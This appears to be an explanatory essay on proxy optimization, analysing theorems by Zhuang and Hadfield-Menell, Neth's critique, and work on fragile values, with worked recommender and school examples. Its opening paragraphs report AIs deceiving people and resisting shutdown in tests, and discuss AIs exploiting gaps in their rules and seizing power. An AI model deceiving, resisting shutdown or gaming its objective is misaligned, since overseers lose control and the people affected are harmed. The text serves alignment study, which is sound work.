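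The weakness of this plan is that developers also want AIs to achieve difficult long-term results. An AI that must make money without breaking the law will earn less than one that breaks it undetected, so the rule conflicts with the goal. The "closest unblocked strategy" problem then returns, because the AI may find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. If it searches hard for such gaps, it can exploit errors in its concept of lying, just as a maximizer can exploit errors in its concept of value. Carlsmith considers this a real problem and takes it more seriously than abstract arguments that intelligent agents must maximize a single consistent utility function.

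He cites the behavior of existing systems as partial support. When he wrote, AIs had already deceived people and resisted shutdown in some tests, but mostly for recognizable reasons such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue strange long-term goals of its own, though he warned that this could change fast. This evidence supports his view only if AIs behave similarly when they are more capable and have more to gain.

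*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes the opposite approach, using people's innate social and moral drives as a starting point for the AI's own. Carlsmith would rely less on that resemblance, but he accepts that strange motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict in new situations. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange, alien drives to turn down chances to seize power. If developers have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement quickly.

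## A theorem on objectives that leave something out

In the 20-hour school week, a higher P could mean a lower T because tested subjects took hours from everything else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) extend this reasoning from two features sharing one resource to any number of features. They treat the problem as economists treat incomplete contracts, in which a principal hires an agent but can't write down every circumstance that matters. They claim that under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person "arbitrarily worse off".

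The claim rests on two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns where the unmentioned features end up, and its proof does not involve T. Theorem 2 concerns T itself and requires many more assumptions.

### The model

A state of the world, *s*, is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. The level of feature *i* is *s*ᵢ, and its floor is *b*ᵢ. A function C measures the resources a state uses. A state is possible if it stays within the resource limit, C(*s*) ≤ 0, and every feature is at or above its floor.

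T and C are both continuous, and both rise whenever any single feature rises. So the person always wants more of every feature, and every feature draws on the same resources.

The person can change the world only through a machine. They give it a P that is continuous, names at least one feature but fewer than L, and rises with each feature it names. The machine then moves the world along a continuous path of possible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about this path except that optimization is *complete*, meaning that P gets as close as one likes to the highest value that any possible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The machine may take detours or waste resources along the way.

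### Where the unmentioned features end up

Theorem 1 is that if the path converges to a single state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. The proof takes four steps.

1. Call the final state *s*\*. Because optimization is complete, no possible state has a higher P than *s*\*.
2. Suppose some unmentioned feature *k* is still above its floor in *s*\*. Lower it slightly, without going past the floor. C falls, which frees some resources.
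3. Spend part of what was freed on raising a named feature *j*. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase keeps the state affordable.
4. P ignores *k* and rises with *j*, so the new state has a higher P than *s*\*. This contradicts step 1, so *k* must have been at its floor.

The machine might never converge and instead keep shuffling the named features among several states with equally high P. The same argument shows that the unmentioned features still approach their floors, as long as the possible states are bounded.

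This is close to Russell's remark that an optimizer will often set the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. Under these assumptions, the optimizer always sets them to their lowest values, because maintaining any feature takes resources.

The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use T, so the theorem holds whatever the person values, but it also can't show that anyone is harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". In the school example, the parents who thought an hour of other subjects was worth half an hour of tested ones had no shortfall, even though the other subjects ended at zero.

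### A recommender system

The paper's worked example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions rather than clicks), content diversity and community well-being. T is the sum of these four features. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space. The model represents these limits by requiring the squares of the four features to add up to at most 100.

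Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers choose a P that includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result, T rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. They found an eventual loss whichever two features P included.

They don't give floors or starting values, so suppose that every floor is zero, that P is the sum of the two named features, and that the service starts with the named features at 3 each and the other two at 6 each. The squares add up to 90, so some resources are idle, and T is 18.

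By Theorem 1, diversity and well-being end at zero. The squares of the two named features can then add up to 100, and the sum of the features is highest when each is √50, or about 7.07. T therefore ends at about 14.1. In the best possible state, all four features are 5 and T is 20, so the shortfall is 5.9. The decline is 3.9.

The table follows one route the machine could take, on which it treats the two named features alike and the two unmentioned ones alike.

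| Each named feature | Each unmentioned feature | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Most of the damage comes at the very end. Gaining the last 1 percent of P lowers T by almost 2 points. T doesn't fall below its starting value until P reaches about 94 percent of its maximum, and a machine that stopped at 90 percent would have left the designers slightly better off than when they started.

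Suppose the service begins with the named features at 1 instead of 3. T starts at 14, the machine ends in the same state as before, and T rises by 0.1. The shortfall is still 5.9. The final state doesn't depend on the starting state here, so T declines exactly when it starts above 14.1.

The designers would do better by naming more features. With equal weights, T ends at 10 if P names one feature, 14.1 if it names two, 17.3 if it names three and 20 if it names all four. But if T starts at 18, it falls to 17.3 even when P leaves out only one feature.

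### When T falls below any chosen level

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the final T is sure to be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if complete optimization takes T to the level *u* or below. (If P only returns to near its maximum from time to time, T has to keep returning to *u* or below.) For a given T and C, the theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

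- For every number *u*, the set of states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 and T(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every number *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing P that names fewer than L features, and every unmentioned feature *k*, there is a number B such that if *b*ₖ < B, optimization is *u*-costly.

A set of this kind is *compact* if it is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and bounded, meaning that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. These sets are always closed because T and C are continuous, so they are compact whenever they are bounded. In that case, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or push T below *u*. As Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the definition of these sets ignores the floors, so they include states that are within the resource limit but could never occur.

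To see why compactness forces T down, call an affordable state acceptable if its T is at least *u*. Then:

1. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, there is a lowest level that feature *k* takes anywhere in it. Call that level B, and suppose the floor of *k* is lower than B.
2. Among the acceptable states that respect all the floors, one has the highest P. Call it *g*. (If there are no such states, T is below *u* everywhere and there is nothing to prove.)
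3. In *g*, feature *k* is at B or higher, so it is above its floor. As in Theorem 1, the machine can lower *k* a little and use the resources to raise a named feature. P can therefore go higher than it is in *g*.
4. Complete optimization eventually takes P past that point. No acceptable state has a P that high, so T is now below *u*.

Neth illustrates B with a two-feature example. The features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and T = *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature adds twice as much to the sum as the one before. P is *x* alone. Neth sets both floors at zero, and the table shows what happens if the floor for beauty is lower.

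| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The highest possible T is about 6.64. Reducing beauty soon adds almost no happiness, because happiness can't exceed 4.32, but the machine keeps reducing beauty as long as happiness rises at all. T falls below zero only if the floor is lower than about −4.32, so B is about −4.32 when *u* is zero. A lower *u* needs a lower B.

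The theorem fixes a level *u* first, and then a floor low enough to take T below *u*. In a world whose floors are already given, T can't fall without limit, because it rises with every feature and so can't go below its value when all of them are at their floors. "Arbitrarily worse off" is therefore literally true only when an unmentioned feature has no floor at all. In their discussion of the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a sufficiently low floor as one of two key criteria. An earlier supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), named compactness as the only one.

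On the other hand, only one unmentioned feature needs to have a low floor. It doesn't matter which one, because the original theorem covers every unmentioned feature, although Neth restates it with the words "some unmentioned feature".

Conversely, if the set of acceptable states is unbounded for some *u*, there is at least one incomplete P that the machine can maximize while T keeps returning to *u* or above. This doesn't make every P safe. In the school week, *x* + *y* can be at most 20 and T = *x* + 2*y*. If hours could be negative, the set of acceptable states would be unbounded, since trading an hour of *x* for an hour of *y* always raises T. A machine that maximizes *y* pushes *x* down to its floor, and the lower that floor is, the higher T ends. But a machine that maximizes *x* pushes *y* down to its floor and leaves T at 20 plus that floor, so T has no lower limit if *y* has none.

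Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their recommender example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it doesn't quite fit the model. The sum of squares rises with a feature only while the feature is positive. Below zero, the sum rises as the feature falls, so moving diversity from 0 to −1 uses as many resources as moving it from 0 to 1. A machine would therefore gain nothing by pushing diversity below zero, even if it were free to. T would end at 14.1 whether the floors were at 0 or at −1,000, and no choice of floor could bring it down to 5. With floors at zero, the example illustrates Theorem 1, and the decline follows from the arithmetic.

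### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check by inspection, so the paper offers a condition that is easier to recognize. It uses the *sensitivity* of a feature, which is how much T rises per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂T/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the recommender example, the sensitivity of T to feature *i* is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). When the named features are at 3 and the others at 6, a unit of resources adds 0.17 to T if it goes to a named feature and 0.08 if it goes to an unmentioned one, so moving resources towards the named features helps. When all four are at 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and further moves gain nothing. When the named features are at 7 and the others at 1, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.5, so each unit moved lowers T through the unmentioned features by about seven times as much as it raises T through the named ones. The machine still moves resources because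 P includes only the named features.

Proposition 1 is that the sets in Theorem 2 are compact for every *u* if:

- each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature rises, and tends to zero;
- T and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature;
- raising any feature by one unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

If the world keeps moving in one direction, at least one feature has to fall, because otherwise the resources needed would eventually exceed the limit. The features that rise add less and less to T for each unit of resources, while the ones that fall take away at least as much per unit as they did at the start. Eventually the losses outweigh the gains, and from then on T falls without limit.

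A simple case that satisfies all of this is T = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ with *x* + *y* ≤ 0. The best T is −2, with both features at zero. If P includes only *x* and the floor for *y* is −3, T ends at about −8. If the floor is −10, T ends at about −1,024.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's example with happiness and beauty fails the last condition, because the resources required for happiness decrease without limit as happiness falls, but the set is still compact.

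The requirement that T be a sum of separate terms is strong, because it means that how much a person values friendship can't depend on how much freedom they have. One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, called it "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted it written out in the formulas. Theorem 2 doesn't need this assumption.

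### What the theorems assume about values and about the world

The table sorts the main assumptions by what they concern. For Theorem 2, it covers only the direction that leads from compactness to harm.

| Assumption | Concerns | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More is always better | Values | For P only | For P only |
| Badness has no limit | Values | No | Yes |
| Returns diminish relative to cost | Values, the world or both | No | Yes, in effect |
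| All features share resources | The world | Yes | Yes |
| An unmentioned feature has a low floor | The world | No | Yes |
| Optimization is complete | The machine and its surroundings | Yes | Yes |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that T rises with every feature. One NeurIPS referee complained that they hadn't justified this, but the arguments for harm never use it. Those arguments do require P to rise without end as its features rise, because a machine with such a P always has a use for more resources. If P depends only on keeping a room at 20 degrees, the machine can reach the maximum with resources left over and has no reason to take anything from the unmentioned features. The assumption about P therefore bears on values only indirectly, because people who always want more of something will tend to write a P that rises without end.

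Theorem 2 restricts T by requiring that badness have no limit. If someone's T can never fall below zero, the set for *u* = 0 includes every feasible state, however far one of the features has fallen. The set is then unbounded, and the theorem doesn't apply. Neth objects that this requirement excludes reasonable values for which maximizing a proxy can still do harm.

It is harder to say whether diminishing returns come from people's values or from costs. Armstrong treats them as a fact about what people want, but sensitivity is a ratio, and it can fall either because T flattens out or because costs climb. In the recommender example and in Neth's, T is a plain sum with no diminishing returns of its own, so sensitivity falls only because each feature becomes more costly to increase. Someone who would always trade friendship for fun at a constant rate is still exposed to the harm if each additional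 unit of fun costs more than the last. This somewhat weakens Armstrong's explanation, because the harm he attributes to the shape of human values can also come from rising costs.

The least realistic assumption about the world is that everything shares resources, so that lowering any feature always makes room for more of any other. Often, an unmentioned feature helps produce a named one. Suppose pupils learn more from each tested hour when they also have recess, so that with *x* hours of tested subjects and *y* hours of recess, the test score is *x*(1 + *y*/10). In a 20-hour week, the score is highest with 15 hours of tested subjects and 5 of recess. A district that cared only about scores would stop cutting recess there, well above the floor. Likewise, a recommender whose users leave when the community turns nasty will lose ad revenue, so maximizing revenue may protect some of their well-being.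 It would protect only as much as maximizes revenue, which could be much less than users want.

Physics, law and custom all help determine a feature's floor. A class can't have fewer than zero minutes of recess, and a state that guarantees 20 minutes a day has raised the floor. The implications of Theorem 2 depend on how bad things are for the person when the feature reaches its floor. If the unmentioned feature is how people feel, the floor could be extreme suffering, which is far below where most people are now.

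Complete optimization is also a strong requirement, as the recommender example showed. Neither theorem shows how long that takes or how far P can rise before T starts to fall. The model also keeps P fixed. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people revise P along the way, or have the machine leave the unmentioned features alone, they can guarantee improvements under further assumptions.

### How general the result is

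Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell emphasize that the loss happens whatever optimization algorithm the machine uses and whichever features its designers name. Theorem 2 supports this because it covers every incomplete P that rises with its features and every path that takes P to its maximum, though it doesn't cover every T or every world.

The NeurIPS referees disagreed about how significant this result is. One restated Theorem 2 in plain words: moving arbitrarily far can avoid doing arbitrary damage only if there is some way to move arbitrarily far without doing arbitrary damage. That is nearly a tautology, and the referee thought the paper "in some sense tries to seem more general than it really is" and suggested using a linear T and a convex set of possible states, as in the published recommender example. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences at all. A third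 welcomed the paper for turning Russell's informal remark into a set of conditions. The area chair also valued it for formalizing "accepted lore", and thought this outweighed doubts about how well it applied to real systems.

Both the charge of tautology and the praise seem fair. The theorems follow from their assumptions in a few lines, and they are useful mostly because they show which assumptions the familiar story depends on.

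The model understates the problem in one respect, because it considers only objectives that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls tradeoff proxies, which include every feature but weigh them differently from T. The paper assumes that the possible states are bounded and considers those on the *Pareto frontier*, where no feature can rise unless another falls. It proves that for any point on the frontier, including the one where T is lowest, optimizing some tradeoff proxy leads to that point.

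In the recommender example, optimizing a P that includes all four features but weights ad revenue ten times as heavily as the others leaves revenue at 9.9 and each other feature at about 1. T is then 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that results from ignoring two features entirely. Other tradeoff proxies can bring T down to 10, with revenue at 10 and the rest at zero, but no lower, because in every state with a T below 10 some feature can be raised without lowering another.

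Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They illustrate the result with an AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The AI could still sacrifice satisfaction completely, even with accurate data on it. How bad the worst point is depends on the shape of the set of possible states, which is again a fact about the world.

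Theorem 1 needs no assumption about T, but Theorem 2 does, and this difference bears on the dispute between Armstrong and the 2019 commenter. Optimization pushes the unmentioned features down whatever anyone values, as the commenter would expect, but showing that T falls as a result requires an assumption about T, as Armstrong would expect. Theorem 2 also doesn't settle any particular case in which the floors are already fixed. To find out whether people would end up worse off, one has to compare T now with T in the state where P is highest. In the recommender example, this comparison gave opposite answers for the two starting points.

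## How the loss depends on the shape of the values

When a machine fully maximizes an incomplete P and all features share resources, every feature that P omits ends at its floor. To conclude that people lose by this, we must also assume that a world with those features at their floors is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this premise with compactness, which is roughly the condition that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or pushing T below any given level. Neth, a philosopher, thinks compactness is too weak for this purpose in one way and too strong in another.

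### Two objections to compactness

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty (T = *x* + *y*, P = *x*, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20), with both floors at zero, T is highest at ⟨3.32, 3.32⟩. Maximizing P leads to ⟨4.25, 0⟩ wherever people start.

| Start | T at the start | T after maximizing P | Decline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3, 3⟩ | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| ⟨2, 2⟩ | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 |

Compactness doesn't guarantee a decline. It holds in both rows, because it depends only on T and the cost of each state, yet people who start at ⟨2, 2⟩ gain slightly because beauty can't fall below zero.

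Compactness also excludes every T that has a lower limit. Neth shows that this has little to do with harm by replacing T with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states exactly as before. The best state is still ⟨3.32, 3.32⟩, and maximizing P still leads to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds. He adds that utilities without limits cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

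### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where T is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature *k* is above its floor at the start, and the start has a higher T than every feasible state in which *k* is at its floor.

Let *a* again be the starting state, *b* the best state for T, and *p* the state where P is highest. All the unmentioned features are at their floors in *p*. Under Minimal Balance, no best state has all of them at their floors, so T(*p*) is below T(*b*) and there is a shortfall. Under Actual Balance, T(*p*) is below T(*a*) and there is a decline. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because *b* is at least as good as *a* and so can't have *k* at its floor.

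Neth illustrates both conditions with a university department that counts its publications but doesn't measure their significance. Minimal Balance holds if research success is greatest when the papers have at least some significance. Actual Balance holds if the department's papers have some significance now and no number of worthless papers would be as good as what it already produces. Either condition allows the department to trade a little significance for more papers.

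To defend Minimal Balance, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, and P to the deal that some of them would make if the others were absent. A reasonable bargain wouldn't leave the absent parties with nothing. But the analogy relies on much of what he uses it to support. In John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which Neth cites, the parties choose the split with the highest product of their gains, and that product is zero if anyone gains nothing. If T adds the features up instead, the best split may well give one of them nothing.

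His case for Actual Balance is that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up.

A decline can also occur without Actual Balance. Suppose 10 units of resources can be divided among *x*, *y* and *z*, with T = √*x* + √*y* + √*z* and P = *x* + *z*/2. People start with 1 unit of *x*, 3 of *y* and 1 of *z*, so T is 3.73. Maximizing P puts all 10 units into *x*, and T falls to 3.16. Actual Balance fails because 5 units each of *x* and *z* would give a T of 4.47 even with *y* at zero. The decline here comes from the relative weights of *x* and *z* in P.

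When there are only two features and T rises with both, Actual Balance is equivalent to T declining. It is more useful when there are many features, because it depends on P only through which features P omits. Establishing it for one feature therefore gives a warning against every P that omits that feature. It also covers more policies than Armstrong's inequality in *All I know is Goodhart*, which applies only to the single policy that maximizes P. Actual Balance counts against all policies that drive *k* to its floor and, because T is continuous, against those that leave *k* above it by a very small margin, whose size depends on T.

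### What each condition has to measure

The conditions also differ in how much they require of the scale on which T is measured. Neth works out which changes to that scale preserve each condition.

| Condition | Still holds if T is replaced by | So it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | *c*T + *d*, for any positive *c* and any *d* | Differences in value that people can compare in size |
| Actual Balance | Any function that ranks the states the same way | A ranking of states |
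| Minimal Balance | Any function with the same best states | Knowledge of which states are best |

Someone who doubts that a good life can be measured numerically could still accept that some states are better than others, and therefore accept Actual Balance. This is an advantage over compactness, but because Actual Balance needs only a ranking, it can't be used to measure how large a loss is.

Neth's two versions of T rank outcomes the same way but give different losses. When T is measured from the state in which both features are at their floors, maximizing P leaves people with 64 percent of the best attainable T on the plain sum, and 97 percent on the version whose values lie between 0 and 1.

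We can distinguish the two by how a person chooses between gambles. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future. A person who prefers the guarantee to the gamble values that future at more than 0.5.

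Neth needs a scale of this kind to measure the size of the loss. His "ideal proxy loss" is the shortfall, and his "actual proxy loss" is the decline. If people would have to give up *c* points of T to discover and maximize it, the effort is worthwhile as long as *c* is no more than the shortfall. In the example, people should be willing to give up up to 2.4 points of T to avoid relying on P. This limit is the same for both starting points, even though one group would have gained from the proxy.

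### Human values or any well-served agent

Let *m* be the highest T in any feasible state where the features P omits are at their floors. If P omits just one feature, Actual Balance is the condition that T is now higher than *m*. It can hold either because T is now high or because *m* is low.

In Neth's example, *m* is 4.25, or 64 percent of the best attainable T. People above that level meet the condition and people below it don't, so meeting the condition depends on how well off they are, not on anything peculiar to humans.

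If T is *xy* instead, *m* is zero. Anyone with a little of both features then meets the condition, including someone who starts at ⟨0.1, 0.1⟩ and is very badly off, so the harm reflects what the agent values. Actual Balance therefore describes the agent's circumstances when other things can replace the missing feature, and the agent's values when nothing can. Most people have at least some friendship, freedom and health, so if any of these is indispensable, nearly everyone alive is exposed to the harm. If all of them are replaceable, people who are well off have more reason to fear P than people who are badly off.

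The two cases also diverge as a system becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI expands the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 65. Maximizing P now brings happiness to 6. With T = *x* + *y*, people who started at ⟨3, 3⟩ therefore break even despite having no beauty, and any further growth leaves them better off. Their shortfall from the best attainable T still grows from 2.4 to about 4.0, because that best value rises by more than the T they get. With T = *xy*, no amount of growth helps. A very capable optimizer may therefore be less likely to cause a decline for people whose values allow substitution, provided it leaves them the extra happiness.

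### Six kinds of value under one constraint

The next table is an invented example that keeps the world and the proxy fixed and varies only T. The two features, *x* and *y*, share 10 units, so *x* + *y* ≤ 10, and neither can fall below zero. The proxy P is *x*, so maximizing it leads to ⟨10, 0⟩ whatever T is.

| T | Best attainable T | T after maximizing P | Share kept | Change from ⟨5, 5⟩ | Change from ⟨2, 2⟩ |
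|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*x*, *y*) | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 to 0 | 2 to 0 |
| *xy* | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25 to 0 | 4 to 0 |
| *x* + 2*y* | 20 | 10 | 50% | 15 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| √*x* + √*y* | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% | 4.47 to 3.16 | 2.83 to 3.16 |
| *x* + *y* | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| max(*x*, *y*) | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5 to 10 | 2 to 10 |

The share kept also determines whether an agent gains or loses. An agent loses if its T starts above that share of the best attainable T, and gains if it starts below. This is why the agents in the two middle rows lose when they start from ⟨5, 5⟩ and gain when they start from ⟨2, 2⟩.

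Armstrong's view fits this table well. The optimizer does the same thing in every row, yet the result ranges from total loss to no shortfall. But the values that show a loss aren't strange or specifically human, and every formula in the first column is short, so complexity doesn't explain the differences.

The percentages between 0 and 100 depend on the scale used to measure value. Squaring √*x* + √*y* leaves the ranking of states unchanged but lowers the share kept from 71 percent to 50. The zeros and hundreds stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the ranking, as long as the state with both features at their floors still counts as zero.

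A T that adds things up can also lose most of its value. If T = *x* + *wy*, with *w* at least 1, and P overlooks *y*, the share kept is 1/*w*. If *w* were 1,000, that would be a tenth of one percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most valuable ways of using resources may be worth far more per unit than almost any others, partly because people report that their best experiences are many times more intense than ordinary good ones. They call moral views "fussy" when few likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and they argue that most plausible views are fussy, including those that simply add up value across space and time.

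However, their argument concerns the shortfall. If someone starts at ⟨5, 0⟩ because nobody has yet discovered how to produce *y*, T doubles when the system maximizes P. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people around the Sun. On a view that adds up value without limit, this utopia would realize almost none of the value possible in the 20 billion galaxies humanity might reach, but it would still be an enormous improvement on the present.

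### Ninety-nine features out of a hundred

People care about more than two things, and a careful designer would list most of them. Suppose we have 100 units of resources to divide among 100 equally important features, and P has the same form as T but leaves out one feature. Maximizing P then gives each of the other 99 features about 1.01 units and leaves the omitted one at its floor of zero.

| T | Best attainable T | T after maximizing P | Share kept |
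|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the features | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Sum of their square roots | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5% |
| Product of the features | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Smallest of the features | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A simple bound explains the second row. Write T = P + *u*, where *u* is the omitted feature's own contribution, and let *u*(floor) be that contribution when the feature is at its floor. Because P is at least as high in *p* as in *b*,

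T(*p*) = P(*p*) + *u*(floor) ≥ P(*b*) + *u*(floor) = T(*b*) − [*u*(*b*) − *u*(floor)]

The shortfall is therefore at most what the omitted feature adds to the best state *b*, beyond what it adds at its floor. The same bound holds for the decline, with the starting state *a* in place of *b*. In the square-root case, the omitted feature adds 1 point out of 100, and the shortfall is half a point. If that feature mattered ten times as much as each of the others, P would keep only about 71 percent of the best state's value.

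Writing T as a sum doesn't by itself make it safe to omit a feature, because the bound is reassuring only if the feature's floor is tolerable. For example, a sum of the features' logarithms ranks states exactly as the product of the features does, since it is the logarithm of that product. But the logarithm of a feature falls without limit as the feature approaches zero, so the bound allows a loss of any size.

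But if a law kept the omitted feature at half a unit, maximizing P would leave the product at 82 percent of its best value. If the law kept the feature at a tenth of a unit, the product would be at 24 percent of its best value.

The 99.5 percent figure depends on P having the right form as well as the right list of features. Suppose designers include all 99 features in P but simply add them up, while T adds up their square roots. P is then the same whether the 100 units are split evenly or all go to one feature. If one feature has even slightly more weight than the others, maximizing P puts all 100 units into it, and T ends at 10 out of 100. When T is a product, maximizing a sum of the features could reduce T to zero even if the sum includes every feature. For T = *xy* in the 10-unit world, P = 1.01*x* + *y* includes both features and weights them almost equally, but maximizing it leads to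 ⟨10, 0⟩ and a T of zero.

The total shortfall therefore has two parts. With *m* as before,

shortfall = [T(*b*) − *m*] + [*m* − T(*p*)]

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from misjudging the trade-offs among the named features. In the square-root example with the added-up P, they are 0.5 and 89.5.

The usual list of human concerns suffices exactly when both brackets are small. The first is small if T can be nearly as high as is attainable even with everything missing from the list at its floor. The second is small if P assigns values to combinations of the listed things roughly as people do, including how quickly more of one thing stops making up for less of another. Avoiding a decline requires only that T(*p*) be no lower than T is now, which is often a weaker requirement.

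Whether human values meet the first requirement is partly an empirical question about people and partly a moral one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of fairly independent factors. For example, a world of happy, free clones could fall far short because it lacks diversity, and a life that is excellent except for chronic pain may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034.

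Even in this model, forgetting a factor is disastrous only if raising the others drives it to its floor. If an AI raised four of the factors to 1 and left the fifth to chance, the average T would rise from 0.03 to 0.5. The case for multiplying the factors is also mostly intuitive. Chronic pain makes a life much worse, but few people would say that it leaves nothing of value, which is what a strict product implies when a factor reaches zero.

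Suffering is a stronger candidate for a feature that a list of good things can't safely omit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which the value of good things has an upper limit. On one version, goods and bads count separately, with limits of equal size. Suppose a flourishing civilization around one star gets more than halfway to the limit for goods. Then a civilization that fills every reachable galaxy but contains a single star system's worth of bads loses more than half of the achievable value. A P that counted only goods would not reflect this loss.

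Another version subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, and the same star system then makes almost no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this version hard to believe. If a million galaxies of goods exactly balanced a million galaxies of bads, adding one common-sense utopia would raise the total value from that of extinction to that of a mostly great future.

### When small errors stay small

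Leaving out even one feature of a hundred is a large error, because it sets that feature's weight to zero. Getting a weight slightly wrong can be much less harmful. The next table again uses the 10-unit world.

| T | P with a 10 percent error | T lost | T lost if P omits *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* + √*y* | 1.1√*x* + √*y* | 0.1% | 29% |
| *xy* | *x*^1.1 · *y* | 0.2% | 100% |
| min(*x*, *y*) | min(*x*, 1.1*y*) | 4.8% | 100% |
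| *x* + 2*y* | 1.1*x* + 2*y* | 0% | 50% |

The product is completely fragile when P omits a feature and hardly fragile at all when P misjudges its importance a little.

The losses in the first two rows are small because T is smooth near its best point. The top of a rounded hill is level, so a short step in any direction loses little height. If the system ends up a distance *d* from the best state, the loss is roughly proportional to *d*². For √*x* + √*y* it is about *d*²/45, where *d* is the number of units moved from one feature to the other. The loss is 0.02 for one unit and 0.09 for two, about four times as much.

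In the discussion that followed Grace's post, a commenter sketched a version for many features. Near the best state *b*, choose directions of change so that their effects on T don't interact. Then

T(*b*) − T(*s*) ≈ ½(*c*₁*d*₁² + *c*₂*d*₂² + …)

where *d*ᵢ is how far the state *s* lies from *b* in direction *i*, and *c*ᵢ is how sharply T curves in that direction. If constraints allow the world to move only in directions where T is nearly flat, any reachable state close to *b* is almost as good as *b*. If they allow movement in a direction where T curves sharply, values are fragile to errors that push the world that way. The commenter warned that the model had many problems.

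One of them is that the model takes the distance as given, whereas an error in P determines how far the system goes. Suppose P = T + *gd* in some direction, so that P wrongly rewards movement at a rate *g*. The system stops at *d* = *g*/*c*, where the curvature of T offsets the false reward, and the loss is *g*²/(2*c*). The same false reward therefore does more harm where T is flatter, because the system goes further. If *g* is 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a distance of 0.1 and a loss of 0.005, while a curvature of 0.01 gives a distance of 10 and a loss of 0.5. In flat directions, constraints protect people only if they stop the system early.

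The approximation also fails far from the best state. In the square-root case, omitting *y* moves five units and causes a loss of 1.31, but the formula gives only 0.56. It also fails for values that aren't smooth. The function min(*x*, *y*) has a sharp ridge where the features are equal, so the loss grows in proportion to the error and reaches 4.8 percent. When T and P are both weighted sums, the best state is at a corner, and a small error in the weights either changes nothing or moves everything to another corner. For a sum like *x* + 2*y*, only a large error changes the corner, and when the weights are close enough for a small error to change it, the resulting loss is small.

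### Errors that are small almost everywhere

The hill argument assumes that P resembles T everywhere the system might go. Cross and colleagues prove that agreement almost everywhere isn't enough. In their model, a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and T and P are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. Designers test P at random states and confirm that it rarely differs from T by more than a small tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, some P passes the test and is highest exactly where T is lowest.

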